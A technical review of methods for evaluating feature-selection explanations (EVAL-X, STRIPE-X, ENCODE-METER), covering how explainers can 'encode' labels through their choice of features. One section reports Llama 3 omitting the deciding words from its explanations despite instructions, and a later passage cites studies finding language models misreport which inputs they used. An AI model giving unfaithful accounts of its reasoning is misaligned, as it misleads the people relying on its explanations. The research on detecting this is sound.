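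Explaining the predicted label instead removes this possibility, at least on average. The prediction is a function of the input, so the selector has no information beyond the input and the ceiling holds again. But for single inputs, the predicted class can still look more likely than it is. The proof uses two binary features, the first equal to 1 with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. The predicted class is certain if the first is 1 and the second is 0, and has probability 0.5 otherwise. The selector reveals the first feature if that feature is 1, and the second otherwise.

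| First feature | Second feature | Share of inputs | Correct probability | Probability from the revealed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The lemma is a weaker criticism of class-dependent methods than it appears, because it requires only that the probability be too high for some input, which is true of almost any incomplete explanation. A selector that always revealed the first feature would also give 0.75 where 0.5 is correct. But its overstatements and understatements would cancel, leaving the correct average probability for the class, 0.70. The selection in the table gives an average of 0.74. The excess is small here, but it comes from how the selector chooses features.

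Class-dependent methods remain useful when the user fixes one class for every input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to design such a molecule needs to know which features raise the predicted probability that it will work. In other cases, they advise reading the explanations for all classes together, but concede that this may be too much for most users.

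### Methods that compare whole label distributions

Their alternative is what they call a distribution-aware method. It takes no class, measures how far hiding features moves the entire label distribution, and prefers selections that move it little. REAL-X already fits this description. They add two methods based on Shapley values, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, in which the value of a subset $s$ is

$$v_x(s) = -\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid m(x,s))\big),$$

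where $p$ is a network trained on random masks. Overstating the predicted class lowers this value just as understating it does. SHAP-KL estimates the Shapley values separately for each input, and FastSHAP-KL is an amortized explainer. For 2,500 retinal images, SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes and FastSHAP-KL about half a minute, after some two days of training.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath expect a distribution-aware method to highlight a suitable mix of features for and against the prediction. For the input with five clues for and four against, the ranking with the best average log score gives such a mix by putting two supporting clues first and then alternating between opposing and supporting ones. This keeps the evaluator's probability between 70% and 84%.

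SHAP-KL does not produce this ranking. Its exact attributions are 0.096 for each supporting clue and −0.099 for each opposing clue. An opposing clue improves the prediction only when the subset already has at least two more supporting clues than opposing ones. In most subsets it moves the probability away from 70%, and the Shapley value averages over all subsets. The five top-ranked features are therefore the five supporting clues, and revealing them gives a probability of 98.6% again. Valuing each subset correctly does not ensure that the top-ranked features together give the correct probability.

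The experiments also only partly support distribution-aware methods. The clearest test compares methods that differ mainly in how they value a subset. SHAP-S and FastSHAP, which explain the predicted class here, are the class-dependent counterparts of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. The scores are log-likelihoods averaged over selections of increasing size, so higher is better. The last row comes from an additional test on CIFAR-10, which contains small everyday photographs.

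| Dataset | SHAP-S | SHAP-KL | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
| Retinal images | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.461 | −1.008 | – | – |

The distribution-aware version did better in both pairs on electrocardiograms and by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. On retinal images, the gain was large for the amortized pair but within the margin of error for the other. On discharge summaries, the class-dependent versions were slightly ahead, though the confidence intervals overlap. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath say such reversals occur because neither of their methods optimizes the score directly, and they do not recommend either approach in general for explaining the predicted label.

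Distribution-aware methods are recommended for explaining the observed label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally scored no higher than the full input, as the theory requires. The exceptions were slight excesses on the retinal images and the discharge summaries, which can only come from errors in the trained evaluator. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full input's score by more than that, so evaluator error is unlikely to explain most of their advantage.

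## Errors of the trained evaluator on small selections

The theorem that rules out encoding at the best EVAL-X score assumes that the evaluator outputs $F(y \mid x_S)$ exactly for every subset $S$. A trained network only approximates this distribution, and it receives the least information from the very small selections that explainers are built to produce.

### The masks that training covers

EVAL-X's training masks keep each feature with probability 0.5. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, the number of pixels kept therefore averages 392, with a standard deviation of

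$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 14.$$

About 96% of the masks keep between 364 and 420 pixels. A mask of ten pixels lies 27 standard deviations below the average, and the probability of drawing one that small is roughly $10^{-214}$, so the evaluator's outputs for one or ten pixels are extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues trained their explainers for 500 passes over 60,000 images. If the evaluator trained for as long, it received 30 million masks, and the smallest probably kept about 316 pixels.

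When every subset of the 784 pixels has the same weight, nearly all of them contain about half the pixels. The whole image and the blank image are equally badly covered, each with probability $2^{-784}$. The whole image's score, which is the ceiling in the theorem, is therefore also an extrapolation.

The problem is smaller when there are fewer features. In the experiment with a colour patch and two animal photographs, each image has four patches, so there are only 16 possible masks, and random masks would cover all of them many times.

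Extrapolation doesn't necessarily cause errors. For example, the evaluator's near-chance accuracy on L2X's one-pixel explanations is about right. But this doesn't show that the evaluator handles small selections well, because a network that gave the same answer for every nearly blank image would also score near chance.

### How an error can reward a code

Let $P$ be the label distribution given both the revealed values and the selection, $F(\cdot \mid x_S, E_S = 1)$, and let $q$ be the trained evaluator. The trained evaluator's expected score differs from the exact evaluator's by

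$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P\,\|\,F(\cdot \mid x_S)\big) - \text{KL}\big(P\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_S)\big)\Big].$$

The first term measures the information about the label that the selection adds to the revealed values. It is zero for an explainer that doesn't encode, so the evaluator's errors can only lower that explainer's score. If the explainer does encode, errors can lower the score or, if they happen to move $q$ toward $P$, raise it by at most the first term.

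Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case with four features. Two are fair bits, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 exactly when they differ. The other two are random noise. Suppose the evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 1 when it receives only the first noise feature, and gives label 0 a probability of 1 when it receives only the second. An explainer can then compute the label from the two bits and reveal the first noise feature if the label is 1 or the second if it is 0. The evaluator always gives the correct label a probability of 1, so the explainer gets the maximum score of 0 without revealing a relevant feature. An exact evaluator would output 0.5 in both cases, for a score of −0.693.

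This is a position-based code that the evaluator decodes by accident, although it never trained on the selector's masks. Much smaller errors are enough to distort the ranking. If the evaluator's probabilities are 0.6 where they should be 0.5, the noise selection scores $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.511$. Neither bit predicts the label by itself, so a single-feature selection that does not encode the label can score at most −0.693.

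An explainer must find such errors to benefit from them. REAL-X's selector can exploit the errors of its own predictor, but the gain transfers to EVAL-X only where the two networks make the same errors. The attack on film reviews suggests that separately trained networks respond similarly to tiny selections, since single tokens chosen with substitute networks also worked on another network. Some of those tokens probably carry real sentiment, though, and accuracy doesn't show whether a token worked for that reason or because the networks share an error.

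### A direct check with eleven features

For their synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets of the eleven features and treated these networks as ground truth. The table gives the AUROC of the same selections under EVAL-X and, after the slash, under the separate networks.

| Explainer | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
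| REAL-X | 0.774 / 0.798 | 0.804 / 0.807 | 0.873 / 0.876 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 / 0.773 | 0.773 / 0.777 | 0.867 / 0.870 |
| INVASE | 0.740 / 0.767 | 0.783 / 0.788 | 0.868 / 0.870 |
| L2X | 0.742 / 0.759 | 0.771 / 0.776 | 0.848 / 0.849 |

EVAL-X gives the lower value in all twelve comparisons. On the second and third datasets the difference is at most 0.005. On the first it ranges from 0.011 for BASE-X to 0.027 for INVASE, enough to swap INVASE and L2X in the ranking. Jethani and colleagues' conclusion that the trend among the methods is conserved holds for REAL-X's lead, but not for small differences between the other explainers.

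The check on synthetic data provides little evidence about images. The synthetic training set has 10,000 examples, so 1,000 passes over it produce ten million masks, and each of the 2,048 subsets would appear about 4,900 times. Even the one-feature subsets were well covered, and the remaining errors come from fitting so many prediction problems with one network. On MNIST, the evaluator also has to extrapolate to subsets it didn't see in training, and training a separate network for each of about $10^{236}$ subsets is infeasible. The comparison also used AUROC, whereas the theorem requires accurate probabilities.

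### Retinal images that scored better with parts hidden

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath found that FastSHAP-KL's selections from retinal images scored slightly higher than the whole images. This shows, without any ground truth, that the evaluator scored the whole images too low. The evaluator's output for a selection is a function of the input, and no function of the input can have a higher expected log-likelihood than $F(y \mid x)$, however wrong the evaluator is. The whole images' score must therefore be too low by at least the difference, apart from sampling error in the test set. The selections' own score may be too high, too low or correct.

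Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath suggest that the network may fit subsets with fewer features more easily. They had checked the network on whole images, where its AUROC was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for the original classifier. But AUROC measures only how well a network ranks images, and a network can rank them well while giving them poor probabilities, so this check could not rule out the error.

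The errors may also arise because the test set has a different mix of grades from the full collection. In the full collection, 73.5% of the images are normal and 2% show the most severe grade of disease, while the 2,500 test images were split equally among all five grades. Even an evaluator that had learned the collection's probabilities perfectly would assign far too much probability to the normal grade on these images.

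This mismatch alone can reverse the order. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a disease, and that each of two tests is positive for 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, independently of the other test. The evaluator uses these exact rates. The selector reveals a positive result if there is one and the first result otherwise.

| Patients in the test set | Both results revealed | One result revealed |
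|---|---|---|
| 10% sick, as in the population | −0.267 | −0.298 |
| 50% sick | −0.947 | −0.928 |

In the balanced test set, the evaluator underestimates the probability of disease, and the selector's preference for positive results partly offsets this. Something similar may account for some or all of the excess on the retinal images. Testing on images in their natural proportions, or adjusting the evaluator's outputs to the test set's proportions, would show how much. This can't explain the slight excess on discharge summaries, because that dataset was balanced before it was split into training and test sets. That excess must be due to fitting error or chance, with only 584 summaries in the test set.

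### Covering small selections in training

The simplest remedy is to draw more small masks, still independently of the input, which leaves the optimum unchanged. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, took this approach for the surrogate that their amortized explainer learns from. They drew its masks from the Shapley kernel, the weighting of subsets used to compute Shapley values. With $d$ features, the probability that a mask keeps $k$ of them is

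$$P(k) \propto \frac{1}{k(d-k)}, \qquad 0 < k < d.$$

For 784 pixels, about 7% of these masks would keep a single pixel and 20% would keep ten or fewer. Masks that keep nearly all the pixels would be equally common. The drawback is that only 2% of the masks would keep between 364 and 420 pixels, the middle range where almost all of EVAL-X's masks lie.

They chose the kernel because the explainer's own training would use such subsets. For the separate model that evaluates the finished explanations, they went back to uniformly random subsets. Each image had 196 blocks, so a mask kept 98 on average, with a standard deviation of 7. But the evaluation revealed anywhere from 0% to 100% of each image, so the model had to extrapolate at both ends of that range.

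Random selections of every size still don't cover every possible selection. There are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose ten pixels out of 784. A random choice scatters them over the image, while a selector may place all ten on one stroke of the digit.

The evaluator can be trained on the kinds of selections it will have to score. In one of their procedures, Puli and colleagues list the selections that an explainer can make and draw the evaluator's training masks uniformly from that list. This is safe even though the masks come from the explainer, because the random draw makes them independent of the input. When almost every image has its own mask, the same idea would mean pairing each image with the mask that the explainer chose for another, randomly drawn image. This approach requires a new evaluator for every explainer, so two explainers' scores would no longer share the same errors.

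Training a network on INVASE's shuffled masks could resolve INVASE's ambiguous MNIST result. If the network classified INVASE's selections about as accurately as INVASE's own predictor, the drop in accuracy under EVAL-X would be due to EVAL-X's errors. If the network did no better than EVAL-X, INVASE's masks probably encoded the digit.

*F-Fidelity* instead keeps the test within the range of the training masks. It fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with up to a fixed share of the features removed, then never removes more than that share when scoring an explanation. Its experiments degraded an explainer with increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct ranking was known. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics, one of which sometimes rated random explanations above correct ones. But with a limit of one half, a ten-pixel explanation of an MNIST digit would always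 appear with at least 382 other pixels, so the score could not show whether the ten pixels are enough by themselves, which is what EVAL-X is supposed to measure.

### Filling in the hidden features

Another approach avoids masked inputs altogether. The distribution that EVAL-X estimates is an average over the hidden features:

$$F(y \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(y \mid x) \,\big|\, x_S\big].$$

A conditional generative model can draw plausible values for the hidden features, and an ordinary classifier can then predict the label from each completed input. The average of these predictions estimates the left-hand side. Puli and colleagues averaged over 500 draws in their simulations. The draws were easy to make because the features had known distributions and were independent, so the hidden values did not depend on the revealed ones.

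With images, the difficulty lies in the generator rather than the classifier. Given a single pixel, the generator would have to produce all ten digits in the right proportions, and any digit it produced too often would bias the score. Each score also takes many predictions instead of one.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

Held-out data can expose some of the errors of any estimator. Puli and colleagues suggest choosing between estimators, or combining them, by their average log-likelihood on random subsets of the features in held-out inputs. If those subsets keep half of the features on average, the check misses small selections for the same reason that training does, so each selection size has to be checked separately.

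An exact evaluator predicts the class frequencies when every feature is hidden, and its average log-likelihood never falls as random masks reveal more features. The evaluator in the exclusive-or example would fail this test. If it is 99% sure of its wrong answers instead of completely sure, its average log-likelihood falls from −0.693 on a blank input to about −1.50 over random one-feature masks.

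Averages over random masks can miss errors on the few subsets that a selector has learned to exploit. Shuffling the explainer's own masks among the inputs is a more demanding test. In the example, the two noise features would then score −2.31, because the choice between them would no longer depend on the label.

Once a check has found errors, calibration can reduce them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that recognizes a brain tumour in a scan but answers "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumour remains visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a linear correction to its raw class scores $z$:

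$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

The fitting procedure masks inputs at random and adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the classifier's decision on the complete input. With ten classes, $W$ and $b$ have only 110 parameters in total, and the fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent doesn't get stuck in a poor local solution. The method also works for commercial models that return class scores but don't allow retraining. On brain scans, medical exam questions and patient records, separate corrections for different shares of hidden features reduced the bias more than a single correction fitted with half the features hidden. Sridhar and colleagues tested the method with LIME and SHAP, but not with learned selectors.

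An evaluator of small selections would need finer steps between those shares. In the image experiments, the largest share of hidden pixels was 15/16, which would leave 49 of MNIST's 784 pixels visible. A linear correction is also limited because it receives only the class scores, not the mask. It would fix the exclusive-or example, because the evaluator's confident answers to one-feature inputs are right only half of the time, so the best correction ignores them and outputs 0.5. But if another feature did reveal the label, the correction would also weaken the evaluator's justified confidence in that feature. Calibration by size makes the probabilities right on average over random masks of that size, but a selector can still favour the masks on which they are wrong.

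## STRIPE-X: adding a penalty for information carried by the selection

An EVAL-X score rules out encoding only if it is the best possible score. Below the maximum, an encoding selection can score higher than a non-encoding one of the same size. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed a second evaluator, STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator". It takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that the selection carries beyond the revealed values.

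### The penalty

By definition, an explainer encodes if the label depends on the event of selection, $E_S$, once the revealed values are known. ENCODE-METER measures how strong this dependence is. For an explainer $e$ it is

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(S,a)}\big[\, I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S = a)\,\big],$$

where the average runs over the explanations $(S,a)$ that the explainer produces. The mutual information inside the brackets concerns all inputs that share the values $a$, including those for which the explainer selected something else. It is the average drop in uncertainty about the label on learning whether the explainer selected $S$. STRIPE-X is then

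$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\,\phi(e),$$

with a weight $\alpha$ that the user sets. Puli and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$ throughout.

In the switch example, one explanation the encoding selection produces is $a = 1$. Given this value alone, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, so the uncertainty is 0.611 nats. The selector reveals $a$ for half of the inputs with $a = 1$. For that half, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.325 nats. For the other half, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The average uncertainty is 0.509 nats, so knowing whether the selector revealed $a$ removes 0.102 nats. By symmetry, the other three explanations give the same figure.

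| What the selector reveals | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X, $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | No | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Only the bit that the label follows | Yes | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Only $c$ if the likelier label is 0, nothing if it is 1 | Yes | −0.693 | 0.368 | −8.05 |

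The non-encoding selections keep their EVAL-X scores, and both encoding selections now score below all of them. In the last row, an outright code and the useless selection "always $c$" also get different scores, whereas EVAL-X scores them the same.

### Estimating ENCODE-METER

On real data, somebody has to estimate the mutual information. Because it is symmetric, it can be computed by predicting the selection from the label instead of the label from the selection:

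$$I(E_S; y \mid x_S = a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(y \mid x_S = a)}\,\text{KL}\big(F(E_S \mid x_S = a, y)\,\|\,F(E_S \mid x_S = a)\big).$$

This form needs the EVAL-X model, which the score requires anyway, and a classifier that predicts the selection. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the different selections that the explainer makes on the training data, and train the EVAL-X network on masks drawn from that list independently of the input.
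2. Train the selection classifier. Each training input gets a mask drawn from the explainer's selections for the dataset as a whole, and the classifier learns to predict, from the values under that mask, which selection the explainer really made for this input. It trains on every example both with the true label attached and with a placeholder in the label's position.
3. For each explanation in the test set, draw labels from the EVAL-X model's output for the revealed values. For each drawn label, compute the KL divergence between the classifier's prediction of $E_S$ with that label and its prediction with the placeholder.
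4. Average the divergences over the drawn labels and the test set, multiply by $\alpha$, and subtract the result from the EVAL-X score.

In the switch example, an exact classifier that receives $a = 1$ and the placeholder gives a probability of 0.5 that the explainer selected $a$. If the label is 1, the probability rises to 0.643, because the label matches $a$ more often when $a$ is selected. If the label is 0, the probability falls to 0.167. The two divergences are 0.041 and 0.243, and weighting them by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.102 again.

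The result depends on taking the labels from the EVAL-X model. When the explainer selects $a$, the input's true label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, so weighting the divergences by the true labels would give only 0.062.

A KL divergence is never negative, so errors in the classifier can only raise the estimate for an explainer that doesn't encode. For an explainer that does, they can raise or lower it. If the classifier never learned to use the label, the estimate would be zero for every explainer, and STRIPE-X would be the same as EVAL-X.

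Every new explainer also needs its own selection classifier. Puli and colleagues describe a generative variant that avoids this retraining when comparing many explainers. It draws a label from the EVAL-X model as before, then uses a conditional generative model to fill in the hidden features to fit both that label and the revealed values. The procedure runs the explainer on each completed input and records whether it selects $S$ again. A standard estimator then computes the mutual information between the label and whether $S$ was selected again. One generative model can serve every explainer on a dataset, but for images it has the difficulty already described for EVAL-X, since it must generate almost the whole image from a few revealed pixels. Puli and colleagues used the classifier in their experiments.

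### The theorem, and what it leaves to the choice of α

Puli and colleagues prove that for any explainer that encodes and any that doesn't, there is a value $\alpha^*$ such that STRIPE-X scores the non-encoding explainer higher whenever $\alpha > \alpha^*$. The proof compares both scores with the negative entropy of the label, $-H(y)$, which is the score of an empty selection.

ENCODE-METER is an average of mutual informations. It is zero exactly when the label is independent of the event of selection for essentially every explanation, which is to say when the explainer doesn't encode. Such an explainer pays no penalty, and its revealed values predict the label as well as its full explanations do. Its score is therefore

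$$-H(y) + I(y;\, \text{explanation}) \;\geq\; -H(y).$$

For an explainer that encodes, $\phi(e)$ is positive. Its EVAL-X score can't exceed that of the whole input, so its STRIPE-X score is at most

$$-H(y) + I(y; x) - \alpha\,\phi(e),$$

and this is below $-H(y)$ as soon as $\alpha > I(y;x)/\phi(e)$. For the encoding selection in the switch example the bound is 0.368/0.102, or about 3.6, so a weight of 20 is more than enough.

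But $\phi(e)$ appears in the denominator, so the required weight depends on the explainer under test. Suppose we add a noise feature to the switch example, independent of everything else. An explainer reveals $a$ on 95% of inputs. On the other 5%, determined by the noise feature, it reveals only the bit that the label follows. Its EVAL-X score is −0.602 and its ENCODE-METER is 0.0023 nats. At $\alpha = 20$ the penalty is 0.045, so its STRIPE-X score is about −0.65. This explainer encodes, yet it scores higher than "always $c$", which doesn't encode and scores −0.69.

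A weight of just over 40 would reverse the order. If the selector encoded on 1% of inputs, the weight would have to exceed 190, and no finite weight works for every fraction. (If the features can take only finitely many values, there are only finitely many selectors, so some weight works for all of them, but it may be very large.) Puli and colleagues call STRIPE-X a strong detector without qualification. Their definition of strong detection requires one evaluator to rank every non-encoding explainer above every encoding one, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this when $\alpha$ is fixed in advance.

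With exact estimates, a STRIPE-X score below $-H(y)$ proves that the explainer encodes, whatever positive weight the user chose for the penalty. A score above $-H(y)$ doesn't rule out encoding.

The penalty can also discourage encoding that the threshold misses. "Always $a$" scores −0.61, so the selector that departs from it on 5% of inputs loses more through the penalty than it gains in prediction. Training an explainer to maximize STRIPE-X would therefore not favor that change.

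### Explainers that use many different masks

The selector in the last example encodes rarely, so a small penalty seems fair. But ENCODE-METER can also be tiny for an explainer that encodes almost all the time.

In the nine-clue example, one selector reveals every clue that supports the likelier label and hides the rest. When the clues split five to four, the revealed clues imply a probability of 98.6% for that label, but the correct probability is 70%. Among all inputs in which those five clues agree, however, the selector reveals exactly those five only 1.1% of the time, because at least one of the other four usually agrees and is revealed too. Because this event, $E_S$, is so rare, learning whether it happened provides only 0.008 nats on average.

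Over all inputs, this selector has an ENCODE-METER of 0.0035 nats and a STRIPE-X score of −0.52 at $\alpha = 20$. It encodes on 96% of inputs, all except those where the nine clues agree. Its score is still well above the threshold of −0.69, and above the −0.61 scored by the non-encoding selection that always reveals the first clue. $\alpha$ would have to be about 70 to push the selector's score below the threshold.

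This happens because the mutual information between the label and $E_S$ can't exceed the entropy of $E_S$, which is small for any selection that the explainer seldom makes among inputs with the same revealed values. The nine-clue selector spreads its explanations over 256 masks. An explainer could also spread its explanations on purpose. We can add ten irrelevant features to the switch example and have the encoding selector reveal one of them, chosen by another noise feature, along with the bit that the label follows. The EVAL-X score doesn't change, but the STRIPE-X score rises from −2.48 to −0.56.

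A different measure, the average KL divergence between the label distribution given the whole explanation and the one given only its values, avoids this dilution. It is also zero exactly when the explainer doesn't encode. It is 0.116 nats for the encoding selection in the switch example, with or without the added irrelevant feature, and 0.202 nats for the nine-clue selector, nearly 60 times the ENCODE-METER value. The measure equals the best log score that a network trained on the selector's own masks can reach, minus the EVAL-X log score. Jethani and colleagues' original comparison of the explainer's own predictor with EVAL-X therefore nearly computes it, if both scores are log-likelihoods and the predictor is well trained. A fixed-weight penalty based on this measure can still miss some encoding, because the measure is only 0.003 nats for the selector that encodes on 5% of inputs.

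Having many different masks also makes estimation harder. The selection classifier needs a class for each distinct selection the explainer makes, and on a dataset like MNIST there could be nearly as many classes as images. The published STRIPE-X experiments all use explainers with a handful of possible selections.

### Simulated data and pictures of cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues first tested STRIPE-X on their two simulated versions of the switch example, one with fair bits and one with mostly normally distributed features. For each version, they compared three encoding selections (position-based, prediction-based and marginal) with the non-encoding selection that always reveals the first feature, which corresponds to $a$. They used small decision trees as the selection classifiers.

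ROAR gave marginal encoding the same score as revealing everything. EVAL-X scored marginal encoding at about −0.4, higher than the non-encoding selection's −0.6. STRIPE-X lowered the scores of all three encoding selections to below −0.69 and did not change the score of the non-encoding one. These results mostly confirm the algebra, since the features were independent and their distributions were known.

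The experiment with colour patches and animal photographs is a harder test of the estimators. Each picture had two colour patches and two photographs of a cat or a dog, and the colour decided which photograph gave the label. The EVAL-X model and the selection classifier were both 34-layer image networks, trained on 8,000 pictures and tested on 10,000. The classifier received the label as an extra image channel filled with a single value.

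| What the selector reveals | Does it encode? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the likelier label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
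| Only the photograph that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher is better in every column. ROAR gives its top score to two of the encoding selections. EVAL-X ranks the best selection first but places the same two encoding selections above the non-encoding selection of a fixed photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding selections above all three encoding ones.

The scores also show that the estimates were rough. In the last row, the difference between EVAL-X and STRIPE-X implies an ENCODE-METER of 0.46/20, or 0.023 nats. If every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog, the exact value is 0.216 nats, because a revealed dog means that the label is "dog" with probability 0.75, and knowing why the selector revealed that photograph makes the label certain. The estimate is about a tenth of this. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the networks' difficulty in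 telling cats from dogs in 32 × 32 pixel patches. For the same reason, the best selection scored −0.34 under EVAL-X, when perfect recognition would give 0.

Because the estimate was so low, the verdict on marginal encoding depended on the weight. At $\alpha = 10$, that selection would have scored −0.64 and stayed above the threshold. A very large weight would have caused the opposite mistake. The best selection doesn't encode, but its estimated ENCODE-METER was 0.002 nats instead of zero, and at $\alpha = 200$ this small error would have pushed its score below the threshold, to about −0.74. On these pictures, any weight between about 12 and 175 gives the right answers. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it ranked the known cases correctly in all their experiments. Someone with a new dataset could choose a weight the same way, by building a few selectors already known to encode or not, though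 that wouldn't show that the weight is right for an unfamiliar explainer.

Puli and colleagues also scored REAL-X's selections. Most of them matched marginal encoding on the simulated data, where REAL-X could select only one feature, and all of them did on the pictures, where it could select only one patch. STRIPE-X put REAL-X below −0.69 each time. The limit made this outcome likely, because the label depends on two patches and REAL-X could reveal only one. The runs show that STRIPE-X can flag an explainer that learned its code through optimization. They don't show how often REAL-X encodes when it can reveal as many inputs as it needs.

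### Words selected by Llama 3

The last experiment in the 2024 paper applied STRIPE-X to Meta's Llama 3, a language model that acted as both classifier and explainer. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short film reviews. Each began with a sentence that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective applies to the film.

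The prompt explained this rule with two worked examples. It instructed Llama 3 to reason step by step, state the sentiment about the film, and explain its answer by selecting words from the review, including every word it had looked at. A selection that included every such word would contain the ending and would not encode the label.

On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film and omitted the ending. In one review, where the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", it selected only "hollow" with the plain ending and only "resplendent" with the reversing one. Nothing but the ending had changed, so the selection must have depended on it.

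Puli and colleagues kept the 8,136 reviews that had one of the five most common selections, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, for both the evaluator and the selection classifier. The selections had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an ENCODE-METER of 0.114 nats, which give a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The score would fall below the threshold for any $\alpha$ above about 1.7, so this result hardly depends on the weight, unlike the result on marginal encoding in the pictures.

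Puli and colleagues conclude that the model encodes even when told not to. However, the sentence of the prompt requesting an explanation also included a request for "as few words as possible". That request acts much like a learned explainer's penalty per revealed feature, which can make dropping a control-flow feature worthwhile. Repeating the test without the request for brevity would show how much of the omission it caused.

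This matters in practice because people train smaller models on explanations written by larger ones. A small model trained on these selections could learn to use only the adjectives, and then fail on every review whose ending reverses them. Puli and colleagues suggest using STRIPE-X to guide a search over prompts or the fine-tuning of the language model. If STRIPE-X used a fixed weight, the search might also find selections that are merely more varied, because these lower the penalty too.

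The result is from 2024 and covers one model on one artificial task. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about how current models select words.

### Research on language models' explanations since 2024

No later paper appears to have tested, criticized or used STRIPE-X, so the evidence for it still comes from the paper that introduced it. Two of that paper's three authors have since moved on to free-text explanations, which have no mask. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to account for the model's output. A selection of features is sufficient when the revealed values predict the output as well as the whole input does, which is also the condition for the best possible EVAL-X score.

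The SCSuff score tests a written explanation by having the language model that wrote it generate other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. The model then performs the original task on these inputs, and the new outputs are compared with the original one. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient and that their scores correlated only weakly with a model's size or accuracy.

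Sufficiency and encoding are different properties. Always revealing $a$ in the switch example is insufficient but doesn't encode, so a low SCSuff score can't show that an explanation encodes. A high score might not rule out encoding either. In the conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues describe the alternative inputs for free text as those that could have the same explanation. If a model could predict its own explanations well enough, then given only the word "hollow", it might generate only reviews in which "hollow" applies to the film. The outputs would all agree, and the explanation would pass even though it omits the ending.

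One of their theorems, which is also relevant to STRIPE-X, shows that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another, unless it fixes the model's output completely. Encoding similarly depends on the distribution. If $c$ were always 1 in the switch example, a selector that reveals only the relevant bit would reveal $a$ every time and would not encode. A STRIPE-X score for one hospital's patients therefore may not hold for another's, even with the same explainer.

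Other researchers have compared the inputs that a language model cites with those that its output depends on. *Do LLMs Lie About What They Use?* adapts insertion tests, which add features back in order of importance, and applies them to several open-source models. Many misreported which inputs they had used, and the larger models were more accurate at their tasks but no more truthful about which inputs they had used. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks language models to name the three factors that mattered most to a decision, then changes the input to measure each factor's effect. The three cited factors did not reliably match the three with the largest effects.

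That paper scores a factor's sufficiency by keeping the factor, removing the other information that can be changed, and counting how often the output stays the same. A control-flow feature would score badly on sufficiency, since the sentiment of a film review can't be determined from its ending without the adjectives. It would score better on necessity, because changing the ending reverses the sentiment whenever the two adjectives disagree. Such a test could therefore catch the omission that Llama 3 made without estimating any mutual information, but unlike STRIPE-X, it needs someone to list the ending among the candidate factors. Repeating the film-review experiment on a current model would take little compute, since Puli and colleagues generated the explanations and computed both parts of the score in less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

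## Explainers designed so that the selection carries no extra information

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X evaluate a selection after an explainer has made it, and both can miss some encoding. Several researchers have instead tried to design the explainer so that its selections cannot carry extra information. One design restricts the selector's input. Another gives the selector the full input but replaces the features hidden from the predictor with random values, so that the predictor cannot identify which ones are hidden. A third trains the predictor against an adversarial selector. Only restricting the selector's input gives a guarantee that holds for any data, but it makes explanations longer.

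### Revealing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues call their method SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion". It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector receives only the features revealed so far and outputs a probability of stopping and a distribution over what to reveal next. If the process doesn't stop, it draws a feature or group of features from that distribution and reveals it permanently. The user sets a maximum number of steps.

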